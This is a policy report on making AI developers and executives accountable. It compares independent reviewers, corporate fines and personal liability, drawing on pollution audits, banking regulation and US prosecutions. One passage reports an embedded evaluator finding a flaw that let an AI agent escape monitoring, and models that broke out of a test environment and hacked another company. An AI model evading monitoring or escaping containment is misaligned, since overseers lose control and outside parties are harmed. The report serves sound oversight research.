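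Suppose a reviewer earns a profit of $400,000 a year from Tarn and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an unfavorable report would lose the contract, filing one costs the reviewer $2 million. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the reviewer $10 million in other business, filing a false report costs only $500,000 on average. Under Gujarat's reforms, Tarn could not drop the reviewer, so an honest report would cost the reviewer nothing. If there were a 20% chance that a back-check would expose a false report, the expected cost of filing one would rise to $2 million.

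### Reviewers inside the building

A newer proposal would give reviewers far more access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent evaluators work in a developer's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. They compare this to the nuclear industry, whose US regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Working on site also eases the security problem, because evaluators can use company laptops and the company can check what leaves the building.

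Two early assessments suggest the access is valuable. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that let an agent escape monitoring if someone changed a single setting. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another flaw within a day.

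That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and OpenAI could remove almost any nonpublic information from their report.

Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised ongoing access. Charnock and colleagues want these arrangements to be continuous, because a developer that decides when to invite reviewers may do so when it expects good news. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Evaluators would report serious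 problems to a named senior employee and, if the problems weren't resolved, to the board. Reporting to the government is a later step in the plan, partly because developers might refuse to take part voluntarily if evaluators could report them.

The proposal relies mainly on contract terms to keep evaluators independent. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They might also have to wait before taking a job with the developer or a rival. But each developer would still contract with an evaluator it found acceptable, and the proposal does not include a central fund or an outside body to assign evaluators.

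| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who checks the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly on paper |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
| INPO | INPO | All the utilities, through dues | The nuclear regulator, through its own inspections |
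| Third-party compliance review | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |
| Embedded assessment | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | Whoever the agreement names, with no pay tied to findings | The evaluator's colleagues outside the company, and readers of its reports |

Embedded assessment improves on the compliance review mainly because the evaluator can see and publish more. An evaluator working inside Tarn could find the missing test in an afternoon. But an evaluation organization that depends on Tarn's goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient even if Tarn pays it nothing, because it can't do its work without access. A voluntary system also puts participating companies at a disadvantage, since evaluators may uncover legal problems at those companies but not at rivals that refuse to take part.

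Copying Gujarat's solution would mean charging all developers a fee and having an outside body assign reviewers from a list. Under Illinois's new audit requirement, the developer still hires its own auditor. One difficulty is that few organizations can assess a frontier developer. Gujarat's experiment began with 42 audit firms, but random assignment for AI developers might mean drawing from a list of three or four.

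Back-checks would be harder too. When two competent engineers measure the same chimney, a large gap between their readings suggests that one of them cheated. But honest reviewers could easily disagree about a vaguely worded commitment, so back-checks would be most useful for precise ones, such as Tarn's promise to test the final version of its model.

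## Does punishing individuals deter more than fining firms?

Researchers have rarely compared fines on companies with sanctions on the people who run them. The best study of personal liability found that bankers took fewer risks when more of their household's wealth was at stake. Fines on companies also reduce violations in some industries, even though the largest fines seldom worry investors.

### Record fines and share prices

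In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) argues that large US companies absorb most fines as a cost of doing business. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, more than 200 times its previous record, and Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day of the news. Coffee finds that other record penalties rarely lowered the companies' share prices either. He also cites the law professor Brandon Garrett, who calculated that fines on public companies convicted or settling between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of market value, or $40 million for a company worth $100 billion.

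Both figures make company penalties look weaker than they are. Garrett's average leaves out much of what a company pays after a scandal, and Coffee himself shows that civil penalties and private lawsuits often cost more than the criminal fine. The share price on the day of a fine is also a poor measure of the penalty, because investors have usually expected the fine for months. Facebook had told them in April 2019 to expect $3–5 billion. If investors expect a $6 billion fine and the company settles for $5 billion, its shares may rise even though it is $5 billion poorer.

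Most of the fall in a company's share price comes earlier, when the scandal first becomes public, and it often exceeds the fine because investors expect customers and business partners to leave. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that companies punished by UK financial regulators suffered reputational losses nearly nine times the size of their fines. But these losses followed only misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not third parties. Reputation therefore gives a company little reason to protect people it does no business with.

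Coffee also compares fines with gains. By his figures, Standard Chartered gained about $7 billion from hiding transactions with Iranian clients and paid $674 million, while BNP Paribas paid at most 30 cents for each dollar it gained from similar violations. These ratios are probably too low. BNP's penalty was $8.9 billion, which would imply gains of about $30 billion. That looks more like the total value of the prohibited payments than the bank's profit from handling them, so BNP may well have paid more than it earned.

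Coffee's argument about who pays the fines is better supported. Institutional investors own about 72% of the shares in the largest US companies. They have the votes to replace a board, but a fund with thousands of holdings loses little when a regulator fines one of them, so it would gain little from watching that company closely. Senior managers may prefer not to know about violations. In one of Coffee's examples, a junior manager abroad bribes officials to win contracts, and executives at headquarters suspect it but never encourage it. The executives benefit from the contracts, while the shareholders pay any fine.

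In *EU Corporate Fines Hit the Wrong and Fail their Purpose*, the German company lawyer Reuter argues that fining companies for breaking competition law is futile, as part of a broader case that the fines violate shareholders' rights. The European Commission can fine companies but not their managers, and most EU countries do not let a company recover the money from the manager responsible. Reuter reads the research on corporate wrongdoing as showing that managers break the law for reasons unconnected with such fines. However, several studies show that companies do respond to fines, which makes his argument about deterrence less convincing.

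### Penalties that changed what companies did

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from US pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). In the year after a state fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

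A mill manager who sees a neighboring mill fined presumably concludes that the regulator is more willing to fine than it had seemed. A study that followed only the fined mill or its share price would miss most of the fine's deterrent effect.

Companies also respond when their liability shrinks. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the ruling with those whose parents did not. Toxic emissions in the first group rose by 5–9%, mainly because those subsidiaries invested less in pollution control. Executives' personal liability had not changed, so the prospect of the company paying must have influenced decisions at the plants.

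The evidence on repeat offending is weaker. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (1992), by Sally Simpson and Christopher Koper, followed 38 US companies charged with serious antitrust violations between 1928 and 1981 and found only modest signs that punishment made a company less likely to offend again. With so few companies, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also could not measure whether the cases deterred companies that were never charged.

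### Bankers who married before and after a law

Nobody has run the ideal experiment, which would randomly expose some managers' savings to their company's losses and protect others', but nineteenth-century marriage law came close to creating those conditions.

Traditionally, a husband took control of most of the money and movable property his wife brought to the marriage, and his creditors could seize it. The New England states then passed laws that kept a wife's property separate. If his bank failed, a banker who had married after the law passed could lose only his own wealth, while one who had married earlier could also lose his wife's.

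A bank's losses could easily fall on its managers, who typically owned shares in it. If a national bank failed, its shareholders might have to pay an additional amount up to the face value of their shares.

Suppose a banker and his wife each had $20,000, and he was considering a loan with an even chance of earning $30,000 or losing $40,000. If they had married before the law, he could lose all $40,000 of their money, so the loan would lose $5,000 on average. If they had married after it, he could lose only his own $20,000, so the same loan would gain him $5,000 on average.

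*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks run between 1867 and 1880 by managers who had married before a law took effect with banks run by managers who had married after. The banks in the second group borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–1878.

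The design is persuasive because few people decide when to marry based on a future banking career. Bankers who married later were younger, and young bankers may be reckless, but the states changed their laws at different times, so age and protection did not always go together. The effects were also largest for the bankers whose liability fell the most, which youth alone would not explain.

This is the strongest evidence that personal exposure changes how managers behave, and fraudulent lending is close to the kind of violation that modern regulators punish. But when a bank failed, its creditors could collect from the bankers without proving that a particular person had done wrong, whereas a regulator who wants to fine an executive today usually has to prove it. The banks were also small enough that one manager could greatly influence the loans, and the study did not compare personal liability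 with a fine on the bank.

### Shields for company directors

More recent laws have also reduced personal liability, this time for company directors. In 1985 a Delaware court held a company's directors personally liable for approving a merger without informing themselves properly. Delaware responded the next year by letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and other states passed similar laws.

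Sudipta Basu and Yi Liang found in *Director-Liability-Reduction Laws and Conditional Conservatism* (2019) that companies became slower to recognize bad news in their accounts, relative to good news, after the laws reduced directors' liability. The protected New England bankers had also put off admitting losses.

Nevada went further in 2001 and shielded both directors and officers from most claims. In *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies incorporated there were 30–40% more likely than others to publish accounts they later had to correct. Barzuza and Smith think that companies already inclined to misreport may have chosen Nevada for its lax law, so the finding does not show that the law caused bad accounting.

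These studies concern damages that shareholders can claim. Insurance often covers those damages, so it is more notable that the studies found any effect on the accounts. But accounting is only one kind of conduct, and recognizing bad news more slowly can be legal.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is an attempt to make executives answer for their companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making." The regime began with banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

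The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how it works. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and shares the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The regime has four main parts:

- **Named responsibilities.** Every senior manager has a written statement of what they answer for, such as the firm's technology or its treatment of whistleblowers. The firm also keeps a map of who is responsible for what.
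- **Approval.** A regulator must approve senior managers before they start. Firms themselves certify each year that a larger group of staff, whose work could do serious harm, are fit for their jobs.
- **Reasonable steps.** Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the law, including when they delegate.
- **References.** A firm hiring for these roles must ask previous employers about the candidate's conduct over the past six years.

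If a breach happens in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager or ban them from the industry, but it has to show that they failed to take reasonable steps. Separate pay rules let firms cancel deferred bonuses and reclaim ones already paid. Senior managers also commit a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, if they agree to a decision that causes their bank to fail, so the offense doesn't cover misconduct that the bank survives. Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* explains that the decision must also fall below what could reasonably be expected of someone in their position.

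In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for breaching the duty. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to check that the main supplier was ready. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times Abarca's fine. The regulators could tell whom to investigate because the regime had made one person responsible for the technology.

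### Has the regime changed behavior?

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had changed behavior in the industry for the better. The PRA itself advised caution because it was asking firms it regulates about its own rules. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms. The sample size is a lesser problem, because a balanced sample of 120 firms can represent 1,500 reasonably well if they answer candidly.

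Other surveys had less favorable results. Each year the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who said yes rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, though the board also surveyed a wider range of employees over time, which may account for some of the increase. A trade association's survey of 60 senior managers, which Mondaq summarized, found more caution about taking risks but less evidence of change among other staff.

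The most detailed independent study, *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024), draws on interviews with senior people in the industry. Some said that decisions had become more conscientious and that records showed more clearly who had made them. Others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risks to protect themselves. A better record helps a regulator prove a case, but a manager can also write one mainly as a defense. Contrary to some predictions, the interviewees did not think the regime had made senior jobs much harder to fill, and they did not report candidates demanding "danger money." In an earlier paper, *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) concluded that the regime was sound in principle but fell short in practice.

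Sanctions have been rare. According to *Rumblings over UK review of 'bad apples' regime*, a Risk.net article, only one person faced enforcement action under the regime in its first six years, although the FCA had opened 53 investigations. That person was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblower's letter. In a separate case in 2025, a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley and a further fine of about £1.1 million over misleading statements to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

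Firms have also disciplined few senior managers. They must tell the regulator when they formally warn, suspend, dismiss or cut the pay of someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers. With about 7,850 senior posts, that is roughly one notice a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA had also never formally rejected an applicant, though firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, and some of these may have been rejections in effect.

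Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement was a failure, and the low number of enforcement actions alone cannot show who was right. The pay data are also inconclusive. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not show that the regime had led to cuts beyond those that earlier pay rules already required.

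The regime also applied to every bank at once, while banks were adapting to new capital rules and bankers still remembered the crisis. With no comparable banks outside the regime, researchers can't tell how much it contributed.

### The UK loosens the rules

The government now considers parts of the regime too expensive. In July 2025 it consulted on halving the regulatory burden, and in April 2026 it published its decisions in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). It plans to remove annual staff certification from the statute and let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator. It will also repeal the statutory requirement to report breaches of the conduct rules, leaving regulators to decide what firms must report.

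The regulators made some smaller changes that April. In October they proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that this would save firms an estimated £229.9 million a year. That is about £1,650 per person. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers have warned that allowing firms to notify the regulator of appointments could let unsuitable people in.

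These reforms are not evidence that personal accountability failed, since senior managers keep their named responsibilities and their duty to take reasonable steps. Most of the 58 consultation responses that favored ending statutory certification called it a costly formality, but firms have an interest in saying so. The change to breach reports matters more for deterrence, because a weaker reporting rule could leave regulators with fewer leads on individuals.

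### Prison for price-fixing

US antitrust law is the main area where governments regularly imprison executives for crimes that benefit their companies. In a cartel, companies secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Since 2004, individuals have faced up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for taking part in one, and companies have faced fines of up to $100 million, or more in some cases. Actual prison terms are much shorter, but the average rose from about eight months in the 1990s to about 20 months in the 2000s.

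Klawiter (2010) describes how antitrust enforcement came to focus on executives between 1995 and 2010. He was responding to Judge Douglas Ginsburg and the law professor Joshua Wright, who had recommended personal penalties, especially prison, as the most effective deterrent to antitrust crime. Klawiter agrees that prison was becoming the main deterrent but thinks prosecutors and company trainers need to tell executives much more about it. A ten-year maximum sentence does not deter a sales manager who thinks price-fixing leads only to a company fine.

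The most suggestive evidence comes from Scott Hammond, a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who reported that the Division had found cartels that fixed prices elsewhere but stayed out of the United States because their executives feared prison there. These executives risked large company fines in Europe, so the threat of prison, rather than fines, seems to have kept them out. This evidence compares the same people and product across countries, which almost no other evidence does. But it rests on a few cases reported by an official with a reason to praise his agency's methods. American private lawsuits, which can cost a cartel three times the harm it caused, may also have deterred the executives.

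Prison has not made cartels unprofitable. In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande added up US fines, damages and a money value for prison terms, and estimated that the total was only 9–21% of the level needed for optimal deterrence. The estimate depends on guesses about how many cartels escape detection.

The effect of prison is also hard to isolate because the United States improved detection at the same time. Since 1993 it has promised not to prosecute the first cartel member to confess, and employees who cooperate can escape prosecution too. Each member has to worry that another will confess first. The threat of prison makes this offer more valuable to executives, so the two policies reinforce each other, and a fall in cartels could be due to either.

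### What managers say they would do

Criminologists also use hypothetical scenarios, because real sanctions rarely vary one at a time. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and executives scenarios in which a manager fixes prices, pays a bribe, falsifies sales figures or breaks pollution limits. Respondents rated how likely they would be to do the same, how likely they would be to get caught, and how much the consequences would hurt.

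People who thought the act was seriously wrong said they would not do it, and sanctions made almost no difference to them. Among people with weaker moral objections, both the threat of punishment and informal consequences, such as losing the respect of family and colleagues, reduced the intention to offend.

*Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (2007), a later study of US managers by N. Craig Smith, Sally Simpson and Chun-Yao Huang, found a smaller role for the law. The threat of legal action had no direct effect on whether managers said they would offend. Their answers depended on how unethical they considered the act and what they expected to happen to them if others linked them to it, even without a formal penalty. The law still had an indirect influence, because managers who saw a greater threat of legal action also judged the act more harshly and expected worse personal consequences.

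This is a point in favor of sanctions on individuals, because a ban or a public finding that names an executive produces the career damage and embarrassment that these managers feared, while a settlement that names only the company may not. But the managers said what they intended to do, not what they did, and they estimated the risk themselves. Someone who already intends to obey the law may exaggerate the danger of breaking it, which would make the danger look like the reason for obeying.

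### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. The research therefore does not support Becker's formula, in which doubling the chance of punishment deters an offender exactly as much as doubling the punishment. Lengthening already long prison terms deters little additional crime, because people give less weight to consequences that are years away, and those who expect to get away with a crime have little reason to think about the sentence.

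The evidence on companies is thinner, but it also suggests that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) and compared their views of sanctions with how well the homes obeyed the rules. The perceived severity of sanctions did not predict compliance. The perceived chance of detection did, but only weakly and in some of the tests. The pulp and paper study also fits, since fining one mill made fines seem more likely at other mills but did not make those fines larger.

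Punishment is unlikely for most corporate misconduct. Coffee cites research by Eugene Soltes, who found that the internal records of several large multinationals listed at least two cases of misconduct per company per week. Hardly any of these cases reach the authorities. Some were presumably minor, but a manager at such a company would know of many people who broke a rule and never heard from a regulator.

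Making a penalty more severe can also make it less certain. Prison requires the criminal standard of proof, whereas a regulator can ban someone on weaker evidence, and an employer can cancel a bonus on weaker evidence still. Suppose an executive at Tarn faces a 1% chance of prison and a 30% chance of losing a year's bonus. If people respond to certainty as the research suggests, the risk of losing the bonus could influence the executive's decision to skip a test more than the risk of prison does.

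### Putting the two side by side

A fine on a company also costs executives who own its stock. If Tarn's chief executive owned 0.1% of its shares, a $100 million fine would cost them about $100,000, close to what Abarca paid personally. In money alone, a modest personal fine may therefore deter an executive with a lot of stock no more than a large company fine would. The personal fine makes more difference to a manager who has little stock or can sell it before the company is fined. Personal sanctions also carry stigma, and a ban can end a career.

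Coffee thinks executives are easier to deter than companies, but he opposes punishing only individuals because high-ranking executives are hard to identify and convict without the company's help. He proposes a compromise in which a court that convicts a company would also put it on probation and limit the stock and options it could award to senior executives as a group. Nobody would have to prove which executive was at fault, though the court might first have to find that the company's compliance was substandard. Because the limit would affect the whole group, executives in other departments would have a reason to report a colleague who was about to break the law.

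The proposal would also weaken a motive for taking legal risks. Coffee's example is the drug company Valeant, whose chief executive would receive no shares if shareholders' three-year return was below 15%, about 407,000 if it reached 15%, and three times as many if it reached 45%. The company bought the rights to drugs with no close competitor and raised some of their prices by as much as 600%. Critics reply that good executives would leave a company on probation. Coffee doubts this because much of an executive's value comes from knowing their own company. No court has tried the penalty widely enough to show whether they would leave.

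On present evidence, personal liability changes managers' decisions when they are likely to lose something by it, as the New England bankers were. It is much less clear that a severe personal penalty deters more than spending the same effort on detecting violations and fining companies. To find out, researchers would need to compare companies whose executives had become personally liable with similar companies whose executives had not, where both groups faced the same company fines and the same chance of detection. The UK missed an opportunity to make this comparison when it applied its regime to all banks at once. It could still learn something by introducing the coming changes at different firms on different dates.

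## Which people does individual liability reach?

When a large US company settles a criminal case, prosecutors usually charge none of its employees, and the people they do charge are mostly middle managers. Civil regulators act against senior executives more often, especially over false accounting. Personal liability can therefore miss the executives who decide when a product launches and fall on the security or safety staff who wrote the reports.

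### Who faces charges

*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) examines 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that US companies reached with federal prosecutors from 2001 to 2014. In 34% of these cases, prosecutors also charged employees, 414 people in all. They included 26 chief executives, 13 presidents, 28 chief financial officers and 59 vice-presidents. Prosecutors therefore charged a chief executive or president in at most 39 of the 306 cases, or about one in eight.

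Most of the 414 people pleaded guilty or lost at trial, but only 128 went to jail, for an average of 40 months. About 15% had their charges dismissed before trial or were acquitted, a rate Garrett calls far higher than normal for federal white-collar cases. The companies had typically agreed to hand over documents and make employees available for interviews, so prosecutors had better evidence than usual.

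Later scandals produced similar results. In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, Buell (2024) counts 13 prison sentences from nearly 60 criminal cases over mortgage securities and the manipulation of interest-rate and currency benchmarks. For BP's oil spill, General Motors' faulty ignition switches, Volkswagen's emissions cheating and Boeing's 737 MAX, he counts one prison sentence from more than a dozen prosecutions. The second count seems to be one too low, because US courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees, James Liang and Oliver Schmidt, to prison in 2017. Buell doubts that charging more people would raise the conviction rate, because the cases prosecutors passed over in a decade were presumably no stronger than the ones they brought.

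The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brings civil cases, named individuals in 88% of its 672 cases over company disclosures from 2000 to 2014, according to *Corporate and Individual Liability in SEC Enforcement Actions* (Klausner and Hegland, 2016). It named chief executives more often than any other executives. But *The SEC Must Hold Individuals Accountable for Corporate Misconduct* (Schiffrin, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Better Markets, lists recent settlements in which the SEC charged no individual, including cases where UPS paid $45 million and the medical technology company Becton, Dickinson paid $175 million.

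The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Schiffrin chose examples at large companies, and most of the 672 cases that named only the company also involved large ones. The SEC regularly punishes executives, but less often at companies the size of a leading frontier developer. Chief executives of public companies have also had to personally certify financial reports since 2002, which may make disclosure cases unusually easy to bring against them.

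Managers who escape prosecution may still lose their jobs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC or the Justice Department identified as responsible for false financial reporting in cases from 1978 to 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and 28% faced criminal charges. These figures exclude managers who kept their names out of the case.

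*Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) covers executives in misconduct cases from 2003 to 2015, including cases that came to light through private lawsuits or corrected accounts, but leaves out people under criminal investigation. Companies fired only 39% of these executives when the misconduct came out. The researchers estimate that 25.9% of the executives ended up richer than if they had behaved honestly, though they warn that the estimate is subjective. The share was 32.1% where the company had corrected its accounts without an SEC case or lawsuit, compared with one of the 37 executives in SEC cases. The gap suggests that being named by a regulator matters a great deal, although the SEC may pursue the worst offenders.

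### Why senior people are hard to convict

In a large company, knowledge of a violation and the power to stop it often belong to different people. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell 2017) describes how this happened at General Motors. A weak ignition switch could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, and 124 people probably died as a result. An engineer corrected the part without recording the change, which misled the company's own investigators. Company lawyers handled lawsuits over the crashes for years, but nobody told the general counsel. Employees joked about the "GM nod," a gesture everyone in a meeting made to agree that somebody should act.

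When the defendant is a company, some US courts have added together what different employees knew, but prosecutors charging an individual have to prove what that person knew. Suppose one engineer at Tarn knows that the biological weapons test used an earlier version of the model, and a colleague knows that the model then had six more weeks of training. The chief executive reads "test passed" in a summary. Tarn has broken its framework, but none of the three knows it.

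Better records would only partly solve this problem. After the BP spill, prosecutors charged two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter, but the courts dismissed those charges. One supervisor then pleaded guilty to a water pollution offense, and a jury acquitted the other. Buell argues that BP's senior managers bore more responsibility for putting growth ahead of safety, but had less to do with the decisions on the rig that day. Criminal law usually requires a specific act, and setting bad priorities is rarely enough. The UK's Senior Managers Regime reduces this problem by specifying in advance what each senior manager is responsible for.

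Fraud and most other serious business crimes require proof of a guilty state of mind. In the mortgage cases, large banks had sold mortgage securities to other sophisticated firms. A seller generally had no duty to volunteer its doubts, so prosecutors needed an outright lie. They were most likely to find one among traders and other working-level staff, but Buell observes that jurors often see such defendants as scapegoats or as people doing their job. In 2012 a jury cleared Brian Stoker, a former Citigroup director, in an SEC case and attached a note urging the agency to keep investigating the industry. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot and the only person charged over the 737 MAX, after his lawyers called him a scapegoat.

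A jury cleared Stoker even though his case was civil, so a lower standard of proof does not always lead to liability. Tarn's head of product could say they honestly thought six weeks of extra training was too little to matter. Without an email that contradicts this, a jury might believe them.

**Legal advice** can also defeat proof of intent. A defendant who told a lawyer all the relevant facts, asked in good faith whether a plan was legal and followed the answer may not have had a guilty mind, even if the lawyer was wrong. Becton's senior managers consulted attorneys before they agreed to resume selling a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told the company not to sell without clearance. The SEC charged no individuals, though the legal advice may not be the reason. But Schiffrin points out that Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chair, has listed wrong legal advice among the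 reasons it can be inappropriate to blame individuals. A company that expects trouble can therefore protect its executives by involving lawyers early.

### Who pays for the defense

Indemnification weakens the threat of prosecution, though it does not prevent one. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets a company pay an executive's legal costs, settlements and even fines if the executive acted in good faith. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was illegal. The company must cover the legal costs of an executive who wins. It can also pay legal bills as they arise, so even an executive who is eventually convicted may have had an excellent defense at the company's expense. In return, the executive must promise to repay the company if it turns out that they do not qualify for indemnification.

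Prosecutors have limited power to stop companies from paying their employees' legal fees. In a tax-shelter case in the 2000s, they pressed the accounting firm KPMG to stop doing so. A judge ruled that this pressure violated the employees' right to a lawyer and dismissed the charges against 13 of them. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2008.

The SEC usually makes people who settle promise not to accept reimbursement for their penalties, but those penalties are often small. In the fraud settlements that Klausner and Hegland studied, the median payment was $118,000, although the mean was about $1.5 million. The more serious threat was a ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company, which executives received in over 70% of cases and which a company can't reimburse.

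### The responsible corporate officer

One US doctrine removes most of these obstacles. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA told him about unsanitary conditions at the company's Philadelphia warehouse, and inspectors later found rodents at its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated the problem to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him anyway, and the court fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

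Under the Court's test, an executive is guilty if they had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the executive knew about the violation or intended it, so executives get little protection from good-faith legal advice or from knowledge being divided among employees. An executive can still argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. If Tarn's tests came under such a rule, prosecutors would need to show only that the test wasn't run and that the chief executive had the power to ensure it was.

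The drawback is that a court can punish someone who did nothing dishonest. Three justices dissented in *Park* because the judge's instructions did not clearly require the jury to find that Park had been careless. Such a punishment is easier to accept when it is a $250 fine, as in *Park*, than when it is jail. After eggs from an Iowa company sickened thousands of people in 2010, its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter pleaded guilty as responsible officers. Each received three months in jail, although they said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. One judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent, while a dissenting judge thought jail required proof of a guilty mind.

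The responsible corporate officer doctrine still applies mainly to food, drugs and some environmental offenses. Under the food and drug law, a first offense without intent carries at most a year in prison. Garrett notes that offenses requiring no proof of intent are easy to prove but often involve too little blame to be worth prosecuting. Requiring proof of negligence would be fairer to executives, but it would bring back arguments about what they should have known.

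### Two security chiefs

Safety staff are easier to connect to a violation than most executives are, because they sign the test reports, answer regulators' questions, and are expected to know about the problems. Companies also supply much of the evidence against individuals, and Garrett warns that the senior people who control negotiations with prosecutors may sacrifice lower-level employees. Two cases against corporate security chiefs show different ways that staff can be exposed to liability.

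Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier data breach. In 2016 hackers broke in again by a similar method, affecting 57 million user accounts, according to Carpenter (2022) in *Did a former Uber executive’s conviction just make the CISO job harder?* Sullivan and his colleagues paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that described the theft as security research, according to Judge McKeown's appeals court opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). He did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved statements to the FTC that the company's data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

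In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. It was the first criminal case against a corporate official over the handling of a hack, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024). He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025, and in 2026 the government opposed his request for a Supreme Court hearing. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting the cover-up and agreeing to cooperate. Sullivan had told Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time of the breach, about the agreement with the hackers, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

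The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, after hackers had used the company's software to reach its customers. It alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had misled investors about the company's security, relying partly on internal warnings, including Brown's own, that the security was poor. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, leaving mainly those about a security statement on the company's website.

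The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and can't bring them again. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes the decision as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. The law firm Freshfields considers the reversal striking because the SEC had earlier indicated that it would go to trial. No court made a final decision on whether Brown had misled anyone.

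Sullivan's conviction gives a security chief a reason to tell regulators the truth, but the case against Brown could discourage a chief from putting warnings in writing inside the company. A written warning could later help prove that the company's public statements were false and that the chief knew it.

### Do such cases make people less candid?

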